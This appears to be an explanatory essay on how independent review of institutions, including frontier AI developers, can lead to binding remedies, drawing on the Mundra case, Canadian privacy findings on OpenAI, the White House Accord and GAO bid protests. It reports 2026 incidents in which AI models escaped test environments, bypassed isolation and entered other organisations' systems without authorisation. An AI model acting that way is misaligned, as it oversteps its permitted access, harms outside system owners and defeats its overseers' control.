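# Making independent review of AI developers lead to binding remedies

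## What separates a finding from a remedy

Independent review is the examination of an institution's conduct by people outside its management, such as a panel, board, auditor or tribunal. Development banks, governments and social media companies all submit to some form of it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, increasingly do too. A finding is a review body's conclusion that an institution broke a rule or caused harm. A remedy is action to stop, repair or compensate for that harm, and it does not automatically follow a finding.

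In 2011, fishing families on the coast of Gujarat, India, complained to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) about a coal-fired power station being built at Mundra with a $450 million loan from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector lender. The CAO is the IFC's independent accountability mechanism, which handles complaints from people harmed by projects the IFC finances. It upheld key parts of the complaint in 2013. The IFC promised studies, the power company repaid its loan early in 2018, and the IFC took no further action. The CAO closed the case in its *Third Monitoring Report* (2025), describing it as "an unsatisfactory process for the complainants". The communities still have no remedy or compensation, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *CAO closure of Tata Mundra case sends chilling message to project-affected communities* (2025).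 The closest they came to one was a livelihood plan for 24 traditional foot fishers, which did not address the wider loss of income.

### From complaint to remedy

Seven things have to happen before a complaint ends in a remedy. The review body accepts the complaint, obtains evidence and makes a finding. It orders a specific remedy, or the institution promises one. Someone becomes obliged to carry out the remedy, someone else checks whether they do, and they face consequences if they don't. The process can stop at any of these steps.

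A complaints body can accept only complaints within its remit, and a narrow remit can exclude the grievance that matters most. Women born in the 1950s complained to the UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates government departments, about how the Department for Work and Pensions had told them that their State Pension age was rising. The ombudsman could examine the department's letters and leaflets. The UK Government's *Government’s new decision* (2026) points out that the investigation did not cover money the women lost because the law itself had changed. Some development institutions also set time limits for complaints, according to Accountability Counsel's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from lawyers who represent affected communities. OHCHR's *Remedy in Development Finance* (2022), a study by the UN human rights office, identifies another weakness across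 the sector, which is that some people never complain because they have not heard of the complaints body.

The party under review usually holds the evidence. A development-bank investigator typically reads the bank's files, interviews its staff and visits the site. Four Canadian privacy regulators investigating OpenAI's ChatGPT relied on written representations from the company's lawyers, interviews with its employees and the results of its internal evaluations, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The regulators also ran their own tests of the models, as anyone could have done with a public product, and found that warnings about inaccurate answers were not prominent enough. Outsiders could not inspect the training data in the same way, and the regulators depended heavily on what OpenAI told them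 about it.

A finding may be narrower than it looks. The 2013 Mundra audit examined whether the IFC had assessed the risks properly before lending and supervised the project afterwards, not how much of each family's loss the power station had caused. When CAO staff visited in March 2025, they concluded that most of the complaints probably arose from the combined effects of a whole industrial zone, which includes a second large coal plant and one of India's biggest private ports. They thought the project itself had likely caused some of the damage, such as the erosion near the plant's cooling-water outfall. Compensation is hard to calculate without a finding on causation, and an inquiry into rule-breaking need not produce one.

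The effect of a finding also depends on the statute the reviewer applies. After a single investigation of one OpenAI product, all four Canadian regulators upheld the complaint against the company. The federal commissioner classed it as conditionally resolved because of changes the company had made or promised. British Columbia and Alberta classed it as unresolved because models built on scraped data still breached the consent rules in their own laws, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* explains. Quebec's conclusions varied by issue.

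Mundra went wrong most clearly at the next step, choosing a specific remedy. The Bretton Woods Project's *Tata Mundra making a mockery of accountability* (2014) reports that the CAO could then expose the IFC's faults but could not recommend what to do about them. It has since gained the power to recommend remedial action. The IFC therefore wrote its own action plan, under which the power company would commission studies of air quality, fish catches and coastal biodiversity, and take remedial measures wherever the studies identified adverse impacts. The CAO confirmed that the IFC carried out most of its commitments on studies. But the survey of 21 villages described how people lived after the plant arrived, and there is no evidence that it documented the plant's effects on fishing communities. Because remedies depended on the studies identifying adverse impacts, the IFC could meet most of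 its commitments without resolving the complaint.

A remedy also requires someone with a duty to carry it out. MASS, the fishworkers' association that brought the complaint, quotes a US district court's observation that the CAO "cannot compel the IFC to right its wrongs". The IFC had also made promises that its borrower was to fulfil, and its leverage over the borrower came from the loan. Before repaying the loan, the borrower made some voluntary commitments that offered a basis for further monitoring, but the CAO thought the IFC was unlikely to resume its efforts once the commercial relationship had ended.

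Checking whether a remedy has been carried out requires the same access as the original investigation, often years later. The CAO tried to visit Mundra in 2017 and 2018, but the Indian government did not give it permission. It also asked the IFC for further project documents and got none, so it worked mainly from telephone interviews. OpenAI's arrangement with the Canadian regulators is firmer, although it relies on reports the company writes itself. OpenAI has agreed to submit these every quarter until it has met a list of commitments, several with deadlines of three or six months.

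The last step is a penalty for failure. The Mundra fishers sued the IFC in the United States, and in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the IFC's claim to absolute immunity. Lower courts then held it immune on other grounds, according to EarthRights' *Tata Mundra factsheet*. The CAO itself had little to threaten the IFC with. Joe Athialy of the Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian campaign group, told the Bretton Woods Project that by closing the case the CAO was rewarding the IFC for breaking its own policies.

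### Binding, enforceable and independent

Making a decision binding establishes only one of these steps, the duty to perform. The institution has a legal or contractual duty to carry out a binding decision. It may decline a recommendation, though it sometimes has a duty to respond publicly. A reviewer with the authority to issue binding decisions may still lack the evidence to reach the right one, or may order a remedy that does not fit the harm.

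A binding decision must also be enforced if a party fails to comply, and enforcement can achieve little. European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American company that markets facial recognition mainly to law enforcement, roughly €100 million in total since 2021, but it has kept operating, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* (2025). CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that the company left most of the decisions uncontested and did not pay. It appealed only in the United Kingdom. Regulators in the European Union can seize very little from the company because it has no physical presence there, but its executives are easier to reach if they travel. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint that could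 expose them to personal liability and even jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

International human rights standards treat a judgment and its enforcement separately. Under the UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005), states should enforce domestic judgments for reparation, try to enforce valid foreign ones, and provide effective legal mechanisms for doing so.

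Institutions sometimes act before anyone orders them to. OpenAI began improving its privacy protections during the Canadian investigation, in response to the regulators' findings and recommendations, though the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta added that "further work is required". This is weak evidence that publicity leads to change, because the recommendations came from public regulators backed by statute.

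A reviewer can be independent, in that others don't influence its judgment, and still lack the power to make anyone act on its findings. Development-bank complaint offices work separately from the staff they investigate, but they depend on the bank for money and, as Accountability Counsel describes the process, leave any remedial measures to the bank's leadership. The British pensions case shows the difference more clearly. The ombudsman found that maladministration had delayed the department's letters to affected women by 28 months. It proposed paying £1,000 to £2,950 to each of six sample complainants, and redress for other women who had suffered injustice. The government accepted the finding of maladministration and apologised, but refused to pay.

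The UK Government defended its decision by arguing that most of the women already knew the pension age was changing, and that many would not have read an earlier letter anyway. When the department sent unsolicited pension forecasts in the mid-2000s, 59% of women in their fifties and 30% of people in their forties read some or all of the mailing. The government also argued that working out who had lost what, some twenty years later, would be slow and impractical. An independent tribunal might have found some of these arguments persuasive, but the government was judging its own department's fault, and its view of the injustice prevailed over the ombudsman's. In *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman*, Sussex (2026) told a parliamentary committee she was disappointed that the government had rejected her office's recommendations on remedy.

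### What a remedy can consist of

Human rights practice recognises five forms of reparation, which the UN General Assembly defined for victims of gross violations and the UN human rights office has since applied to development finance. Restitution puts people back where they were before the harm, as when an employer reinstates a worker or an AI company reopens an account it wrongly closed. Compensation pays for damage that can be measured in money, such as the income a freelancer lost while locked out of that account. Rehabilitation means medical, psychological, legal or social help. A developer might pay for counselling for someone its image generator depicted in fake sexual pictures.

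Satisfaction covers steps that end a continuing violation, establish the truth or acknowledge the wrong. Its most familiar form is a public apology. Guarantees of non-repetition are changes that make a recurrence less likely, such as the filter OpenAI now uses to detect and mask names and phone numbers in its training data. On their own, they do nothing for a person already harmed, so OHCHR recommends combining them with other forms of remedy.

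Institutions tend to find some remedies easier to give than others. The British government offered an apology and better communications but withheld the money. The measures that the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists for OpenAI are nearly all changes to future practice, with no payment to the people whose information the company had collected. Restitution may also be technically impossible. OpenAI told the regulators that it could not feasibly make a trained model unlearn one person's details. According to the Office, OpenAI instead blocks those details from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training, but only when it can verify that they belong uniquely to the person asking.

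Good works elsewhere do not count as a remedy. For example, OHCHR says that a company that uses child labour in one place does not offset the abuse by building a school in another. At Mundra, the CAO had called for a rapid and expressly remedial response, but the IFC reported on technical studies and the power company's social responsibility programme.

### Three jobs for an AI review body

A body that reviews AI developers might hear appeals from users, check the safety of models before release, or investigate incidents. The obstacles between a finding and a remedy differ a good deal among these jobs.

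User appeals are the easiest to handle. Someone asks an outsider to overrule the company after it suspends their account or its chatbot produces a false statement about them. The complainant is known, the record is short, and the remedy is often obvious. The company can restore a suspended account in minutes. But a popular product can generate far more disputes than any panel could hear, and a ruling for one user leaves the underlying policy in place for everyone else.

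A check before release has no complainant, because nobody has yet been harmed, so it begins only if a rule requires the developer to submit its model. The reviewer needs access to the unreleased system and enough technical skill to test it, and the remedy consists of conditions, extra safeguards or delay. An interim hold is an order or rule that freezes the disputed action until the review is finished. It matters more here than any later remedy, because a warning is much less useful once the model is in wide use. It is also the order a company has most reason to resist, because each week of delay costs revenue and may let a competitor get ahead, and the company can't recover that time if the reviewer's worry proves mistaken.

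After an incident, the reviewer has to reconstruct what happened, largely from records that the developer holds. Those harmed may include people who never used the product, and causation is likely to be disputed. Any of the five forms of reparation could be appropriate, and the cost could be large. The Canadian inquiry into ChatGPT is the closest example of such a review, although it examined a long-running practice rather than a single accident. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the regulators published their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in May 2026. By then the company had retired those models, so the delay would have made an order to withdraw them pointless.

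### Where opinion divides

There are three main views on how to get from a finding to a remedy. The first is that publishing findings is enough, because customers, investors, journalists and legislators will pressure a company that an independent body has shown to be at fault. The second is that companies should bind themselves in advance, by contract or in their governing documents, to carry out an outside body's rulings. The third is that only public law can bind a developer, because a company can abandon or rewrite an arrangement it made itself.

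Advocates of voluntary and legally required remedies disagree about whether publicity is still enough to make a company act when the remedy is expensive, and whether outsiders could make a developer keep a promise it regrets. They also disagree about whether legislatures and courts can act fast enough to matter, and whether they can enforce remedies against a developer based abroad. Another dispute is over how compulsion affects companies' candour, because a reviewer that relies on a company's cooperation may learn less once its findings can cost that company money.

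## What reviewers of AI developers can compel today

Most people who review frontier AI developers under private or voluntary arrangements cannot order them to do anything. The main exception is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, but its members are directors of the foundation that controls the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that includes outside audits. The federal government also has a voluntary review framework, which it has kept confidential. Some developers let outside evaluators test their models, and Anthropic has begun to let them work inside the company.

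| Arrangement | Who appoints the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | What the reviewer may order | Who can enforce an order | Who can override the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor under the White House Accord | The company | Not specified | Nothing | Nobody | The company decides how to respond |
| Federal review framework | The government is the reviewer | Frontier models, with priority access | Terms confidential | Terms confidential | Terms confidential, but the framework is voluntary |
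| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Notice of certain major corporate changes | Nothing directly, but it elects directors | The company and some large stockholders can enforce the trust agreement | A supermajority of stockholders; under the planned listing, founders and employees together |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The company's safety and security practices | Safeguards, or a halt to a release | The Foundation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California | The Foundation's board, by changing the members |
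| Evaluators working inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what an employee can see | Nothing | Nobody | Anthropic decides how to respond |

### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Five of the leaders were chief executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to call AI "super intelligence".

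Nearly all of the Accord's short text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promises four layers of controls and audits. First, it will monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. This monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team will check that the controls work and that problems get fixed. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls are operating as intended. Fourth, an independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

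The duty to get problems fixed therefore falls on an internal team and a committee of the company's own directors. The outside auditor has no stated power to require a fix, delay a model or publish a report. The auditor also checks only whether controls operate as intended, and controls can do so and still be too weak. Similarly, the Mundra audit could examine the IFC's procedures without measuring what the fishing families had lost.

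The Accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises and names nobody to enforce them. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. A moral obligation gives nobody grounds to sue. Companies may still feel some pressure to comply, because openly abandoning a promise to the president would risk antagonising a government that can regulate them and buy their products. But that pressure lasts only as long as the president cares about the promise, and Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules.

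Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories acknowledged that turning the steps into law over time might make sense. Until then, even full compliance may change little, because the six companies had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

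The assurance industry has criticised the Accord for using the word "independent" loosely. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, and it would have kept the same promise as a developer that paid for a thorough examination. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and independent checks on the quality of their work.

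Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would probably benefit from rules that favour accredited assessors. She discloses this, and anyone who reads the Accord can see the gap she describes. Her proposals would make findings more reliable but not binding. If an evaluator found a serious vulnerability, the developer would still decide whether to run more tests, correct the fault or restrict the release.

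Outsiders know much less about the federal review framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, it emerged from a White House meeting on 4 August 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates urged Trump to publish it, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Early access could make the government a well-informed reviewer, but while the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials may ask for a delay or what happens if a company refuses.

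### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust influences Anthropic by choosing directors, and does not rule on individual decisions. The trustees hold a special Class T stock that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh its stated public mission and the interests of people it affects alongside stockholders' profits.

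Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and who are insulated from any financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California.

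*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that by October 2026 the Trust could elect four of the company's seven directors. A majority of the board could in principle hold back a model or replace the chief executive. But one of the Trust's four seats was vacant. If its three directors disagreed with the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was one of those other three, had the casting vote. Directors also owe their duties to the company, so those the Trust elects need not do what the trustees want.

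A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders has always been able to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust's designers called this a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay that predates the company's plans to go public, cites it as a reason to doubt that the Trust has much power. The essay also notes that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The public, whom Anthropic's mission is meant to benefit, has no such power to enforce it.

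Outsiders cannot check how large the supermajority must be. loops found no override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which allows Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the Trust consents. Any power to dissolve the Trust without its consent must therefore be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

Anthropic's planned stock market listing would change who can overrule the trustees. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October. The filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a Class F share, and that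 founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust would take control only once enough founders had left.

Founders who believe in the company's mission may defend it better than investors who bought shares for profit, and their votes could protect a costly safety decision from stock market pressure for quick returns. But this arrangement makes the Trust a weak check on the founders themselves. If the trustees objected to a release that Amodei and the other founders wanted, the founders would need only their employees' support to prevail. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

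### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can intervene in the release of an individual model. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. That September, the company reconstituted it without Altman, under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The new committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

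The committee gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its non-profit parent wanted to turn the commercial business into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop it. OpenAI gave them undertakings that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and that those directors would consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

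The undertakings also state that the committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and may attend company board meetings as an observer. OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

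Unlike Anthropic's Trust and the Accord's auditors, OpenAI's committee therefore has a public official who can step in if the company ignores it. The attorneys general had the most leverage while OpenAI still needed them not to object, much as the IFC had the most leverage at Mundra before the power company repaid its loan. They still have their general powers over charities, but because OpenAI made its promises to them, a person harmed by ChatGPT would have to persuade one of them to act.

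The committee is also less separate from the company than its position in the Foundation suggests, because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. Outsiders do not know how the committee has used its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

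OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed that a board can have full legal authority and still be forced to reverse a decision. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and investors had no vote. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Within five days OpenAI had announced his return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

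OpenAI's board backed down from dismissing Altman because the company's staff could leave for jobs elsewhere, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. No court overturned the dismissal, and neither Microsoft nor the employees had a formal veto. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

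The safety committee might fare better than the board that removed Altman in 2023. That board gave employees little explanation, whereas the committee could present its evidence for holding back a model. Employees would also lose much less from a delay of a few weeks than they feared losing then. A long delay to a flagship product would be harder for the committee to sustain, because it could turn both staff and investors against it, especially if a competitor was about to release something similar.

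### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators may have more technical skill than any of these boards, but they have less formal power. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, works by agreement with developers, who decide what to show it and on what terms. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information.

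The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. In September 2026 the Forum issued a letter on embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer. A shared standard makes it easier for evaluators to refuse poor terms and gives readers a reason to discount reports produced under such terms, but it does not oblige developers to act on an evaluator's report.

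Embedded evaluators see much more of a company's decisions than testers who receive a finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they will have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, talk to staff, check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. This could remove much of the dependence on a company's own account that limited the Canadian privacy regulators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a team from METR this kind of access in October. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

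Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. Its criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially. It is unclear how strictly those criteria will apply to Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it earns money when its customers adopt AI, so it has some reason to avoid alarming them.

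If a developer ignores an evaluator's finding, the evaluator has few options. It can take the matter to the board, where the Accord at least requires a committee to receive its report. It can publish the finding if its agreement with the developer allows. It can also refuse to endorse the developer's conclusions or stop working with the developer, but then it loses its access, and the developer can look for a more accommodating evaluator.

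Certification gives an assessor a little more leverage. Desai describes a new service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the start-up AIUC. The service combines a conventional audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. An assessor that returns every three months can see whether a developer has fixed a fault and can withhold the certificate if it has not. Withholding the certificate hurts the developer only if its customers insist on one, and many people a frontier model could harm are not its developer's customers.

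### What followed the 2026 testing incidents

In 2026, several developers' models escaped their test environments. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. In OpenAI's best-known case, a model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Deutscher reports that the model had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

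The companies disclosed these failures themselves, and then largely chose their own responses. They signed the Accord, promising to stop models from hacking into other systems. Anthropic brought in embedded evaluators and began early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, about evaluating its models. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". All these measures aim to prevent a recurrence. The Accord offers nothing to the owners of the systems the models entered, who would have to negotiate with the developer or go to court.

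OpenAI's safety committee already had the power to halt a release, but a model can break into another company's computers during testing, before any decision about releasing it. The committee's power to require other safeguards is more useful in such cases, if it learns of the danger in time. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

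The people who gave those warnings worked inside the company and still could not make its executives act. An embedded evaluator might see the same danger and have no more authority to stop it. But METR will publish its assessments of Anthropic, so the company would find it harder to keep such a warning private.

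## The case for published findings without binding power

METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic but cannot order the company to act on it. Some defenders of outside review prefer this arrangement because they think a reviewer who could give orders would learn less and do more damage, and that publicity puts enough pressure on a company that is in the wrong.

### What a reviewer gains by only advising

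People speak more freely to someone who cannot punish them. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses pilots, asked them to report their own mistakes and near misses. Many did not trust the agency that could ground them, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names and has no power over licences, and it has received more than two million reports. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, also separates finding out what happened from assigning blame. It invites airlines and manufacturers to contribute experts to its investigations, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

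An AI developer whose model had broken into another company's systems would have similar reasons for caution. If an adverse finding led automatically to a fine or a ban, the developer's lawyers would try to control every answer its staff gave. But they may do that anyway. METR had no power over OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5, and OpenAI still insisted on approving the text of METR's report. Pilots spoke openly partly because the FAA agreed to waive penalties for most unintentional violations that they reported promptly. A legislature could give similar protection to people who talk to a reviewer with binding powers.

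Advisers may also get wider access. Anthropic would probably not volunteer employee-level access to a body that could stop a release, though it can withdraw an adviser's access. Advisers can also address broader questions than a tribunal, which decides the dispute in front of it under existing rules. They can point out that the rules are too weak or recommend a precaution that no law requires, which matters for frontier AI because there are few settled standards to enforce.

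Reviewers make mistakes. An institution can decline mistaken advice, but it must carry out a mistaken order unless it wins an appeal. If a reviewer wrongly concluded that a model was dangerous, a binding order would keep a useful product from the public for as long as the appeal took.

Finally, advice leaves the decision with people who have to answer for it. In the British pensions case, the government estimated in December 2024 that compensation could cost up to £10.5 billion. Voters can remove ministers who spend that much money badly, or who refuse to spend it, but they cannot remove an ombudsman. The argument is weaker for a company, because its directors answer mainly to its stockholders, and a person harmed by its model usually has no vote in choosing them.

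Those who want authority to stay with a developer's board add that the developer's staff understand the model best and can change its safeguards within hours. An outside panel might need weeks to learn what the staff already know. They also worry that if an American developer has to wait for a ruling while a Chinese one releases a similar model, the American company may lose customers without the delay making anyone safer.

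The need for expertise and speed is a good reason to give a reviewer technical staff and short deadlines, but directors still have a conflict of interest when they decide whether their own company should pay for a mistake. The argument about competition is much stronger against long delays to a release than against compensating someone for a past incident, because compensation seldom slows the next model.

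### Does high compliance mean that advice works?

Political scientists and lawyers have argued about a similar question in international relations, where states keep many treaties although no world government forces them to. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) suggests three reasons for this. Officials save effort by following an established rule instead of weighing the pros and cons each time. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests, so they usually have some reason to keep them. They also feel obliged to honour what they have signed.

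On this account, most violations are not deliberate. The usual causes are unclear treaty language, a state's limited capacity to do what it promised, and social or economic changes outside its control. Punishment does little to fix these problems. It is better to clarify what the treaty means, provide money or technical help, and make each state's conduct visible to the others.

Much of this applies to AI developers. A company may leave a fault unfixed because the reviewer's recommendation was vague, or because nobody knows how to fix it. For example, fining OpenAI would not have given it a way to make a trained model unlearn one person's details.

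Chayes and Chayes admit that they start from an assumption. Nobody can measure how often states comply in general, because nobody knows what to count. They ask, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is generally high, but doubt that this reveals much about enforcement. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals chose easier music. States can likewise choose treaties that require little of them.

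Downs and his co-authors ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two states that each charge tariffs of 100% agree to make equal cuts. A state that cheats gains at once, but the other state then retaliates by raising its own tariffs for a time. The agreement holds only if the cheat loses at least as much from the retaliation as it gained by cheating. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5% cut. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the retaliation has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

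A rule can also fail even when everyone complies with it. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, yet whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high.

A company does not choose an outside reviewer's recommendations as a state chooses its treaties, but a reviewer with no power may learn to ask only for what it expects to get, which would raise the compliance rate in the same way. A better test of published findings is whether companies comply when the recommended remedy is expensive.

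### Contract protests in the United States

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, may have the best record for advisory rulings. A company that loses a bid for a federal contract can protest to GAO that the purchasing agency broke the procurement rules. If GAO agrees, it can recommend that the agency re-evaluate the bids, rerun the competition or cancel the contract, and that it pay the protester's legal costs. The agency has no legal duty to comply, because the constitutional separation of powers prevents an office of Congress from giving orders to the executive branch.

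Agencies nearly always follow GAO's recommendations anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO Bid Protests*, they declined to adopt them in full in only seven cases between fiscal years 2001 and 2011. There were 35 refusals over the next two years, but 34 of them came from a single disagreement about which contracts a statute required the Department of Veterans Affairs to reserve for veterans' businesses. In 2016 the Supreme Court unanimously adopted the reading GAO had favoured. There was one refusal in fiscal 2025, and GAO reported none in fiscal 2026.

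The veterans' dispute can support either side of the argument over binding power. Lower courts had disagreed with GAO, so the department had reasonable grounds to resist, and because GAO's rulings were advisory, it could do so until the Supreme Court settled the law. But the Court agreed with GAO, and in the meantime veterans' firms had lost the chance to compete for contracts.

Three legal provisions make it hard for an agency to ignore GAO. The most unusual is an automatic interim hold. If a company protests before the agency awards the contract, the agency must not award it until GAO has ruled. If the contract has already been awarded, the agency must stop work on it if the company protests in time, usually within ten days of the award or five days after the agency has explained its decision to the losing bidder.

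Congress created the hold in 1984 because protests had been coming too late to matter. A House report that year, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Government Contract Bid Protests* (2018), complained that agencies "usually proceed with their contracts" knowing that delay would rule out any relief. The hold reverses the incentive to delay, because an agency that wants its goods needs the protest to end quickly. GAO must normally decide within 100 days. *Bid Protests* (Patton, 2025), testimony to Congress by a senior GAO lawyer, reports that fully argued cases took an average of 78 days over the ten years to 2024.

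An agency can override the hold by finding in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances mean it cannot wait. Once it has awarded the contract, it can also override the hold by finding that going ahead is in the best interests of the United States. GAO cannot reverse the override, but a federal court can.

A report to Congress also backs up the recommendations. An agency that has not fully adopted a recommendation within 60 days must tell GAO, which then notifies four congressional committees and advises them whether to legislate. Two of the four are the appropriations committees, which decide how much money the agency gets.

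A protester can also take its case to the US Court of Federal Claims, whose orders bind the agency. Companies filed 266 protests there in fiscal 2024, up from 169 a year earlier, according to SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report*. The court need not agree with GAO, but an agency that rejects GAO's advice may soon have to defend itself before a judge.

Most protesters who get help never receive a favourable ruling. GAO upheld 53 protests in fiscal 2025, or 14% of those it decided on the merits, according to its annual report (2025). Yet protesters obtained some relief in 52% of all protests GAO closed, or roughly 870 cases. In nearly all of these, the agency took corrective action before GAO ruled. Agencies do not have to explain why they do this, so the figures don't show how many recognised a mistake and how many only wanted the hold lifted.

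The only refusal in fiscal 2025 came in a case where work was not on hold. The Air Force was buying satellite terminals and had told bidders that their equipment must already be certified when they submitted proposals. It then chose iGov, which bid about $180 million but whose terminal needed modification and new certification. A rival, ATP, had offered a fully certified terminal for about $300 million. ATP protested too late to trigger the automatic hold, so iGov kept working while GAO considered the case.

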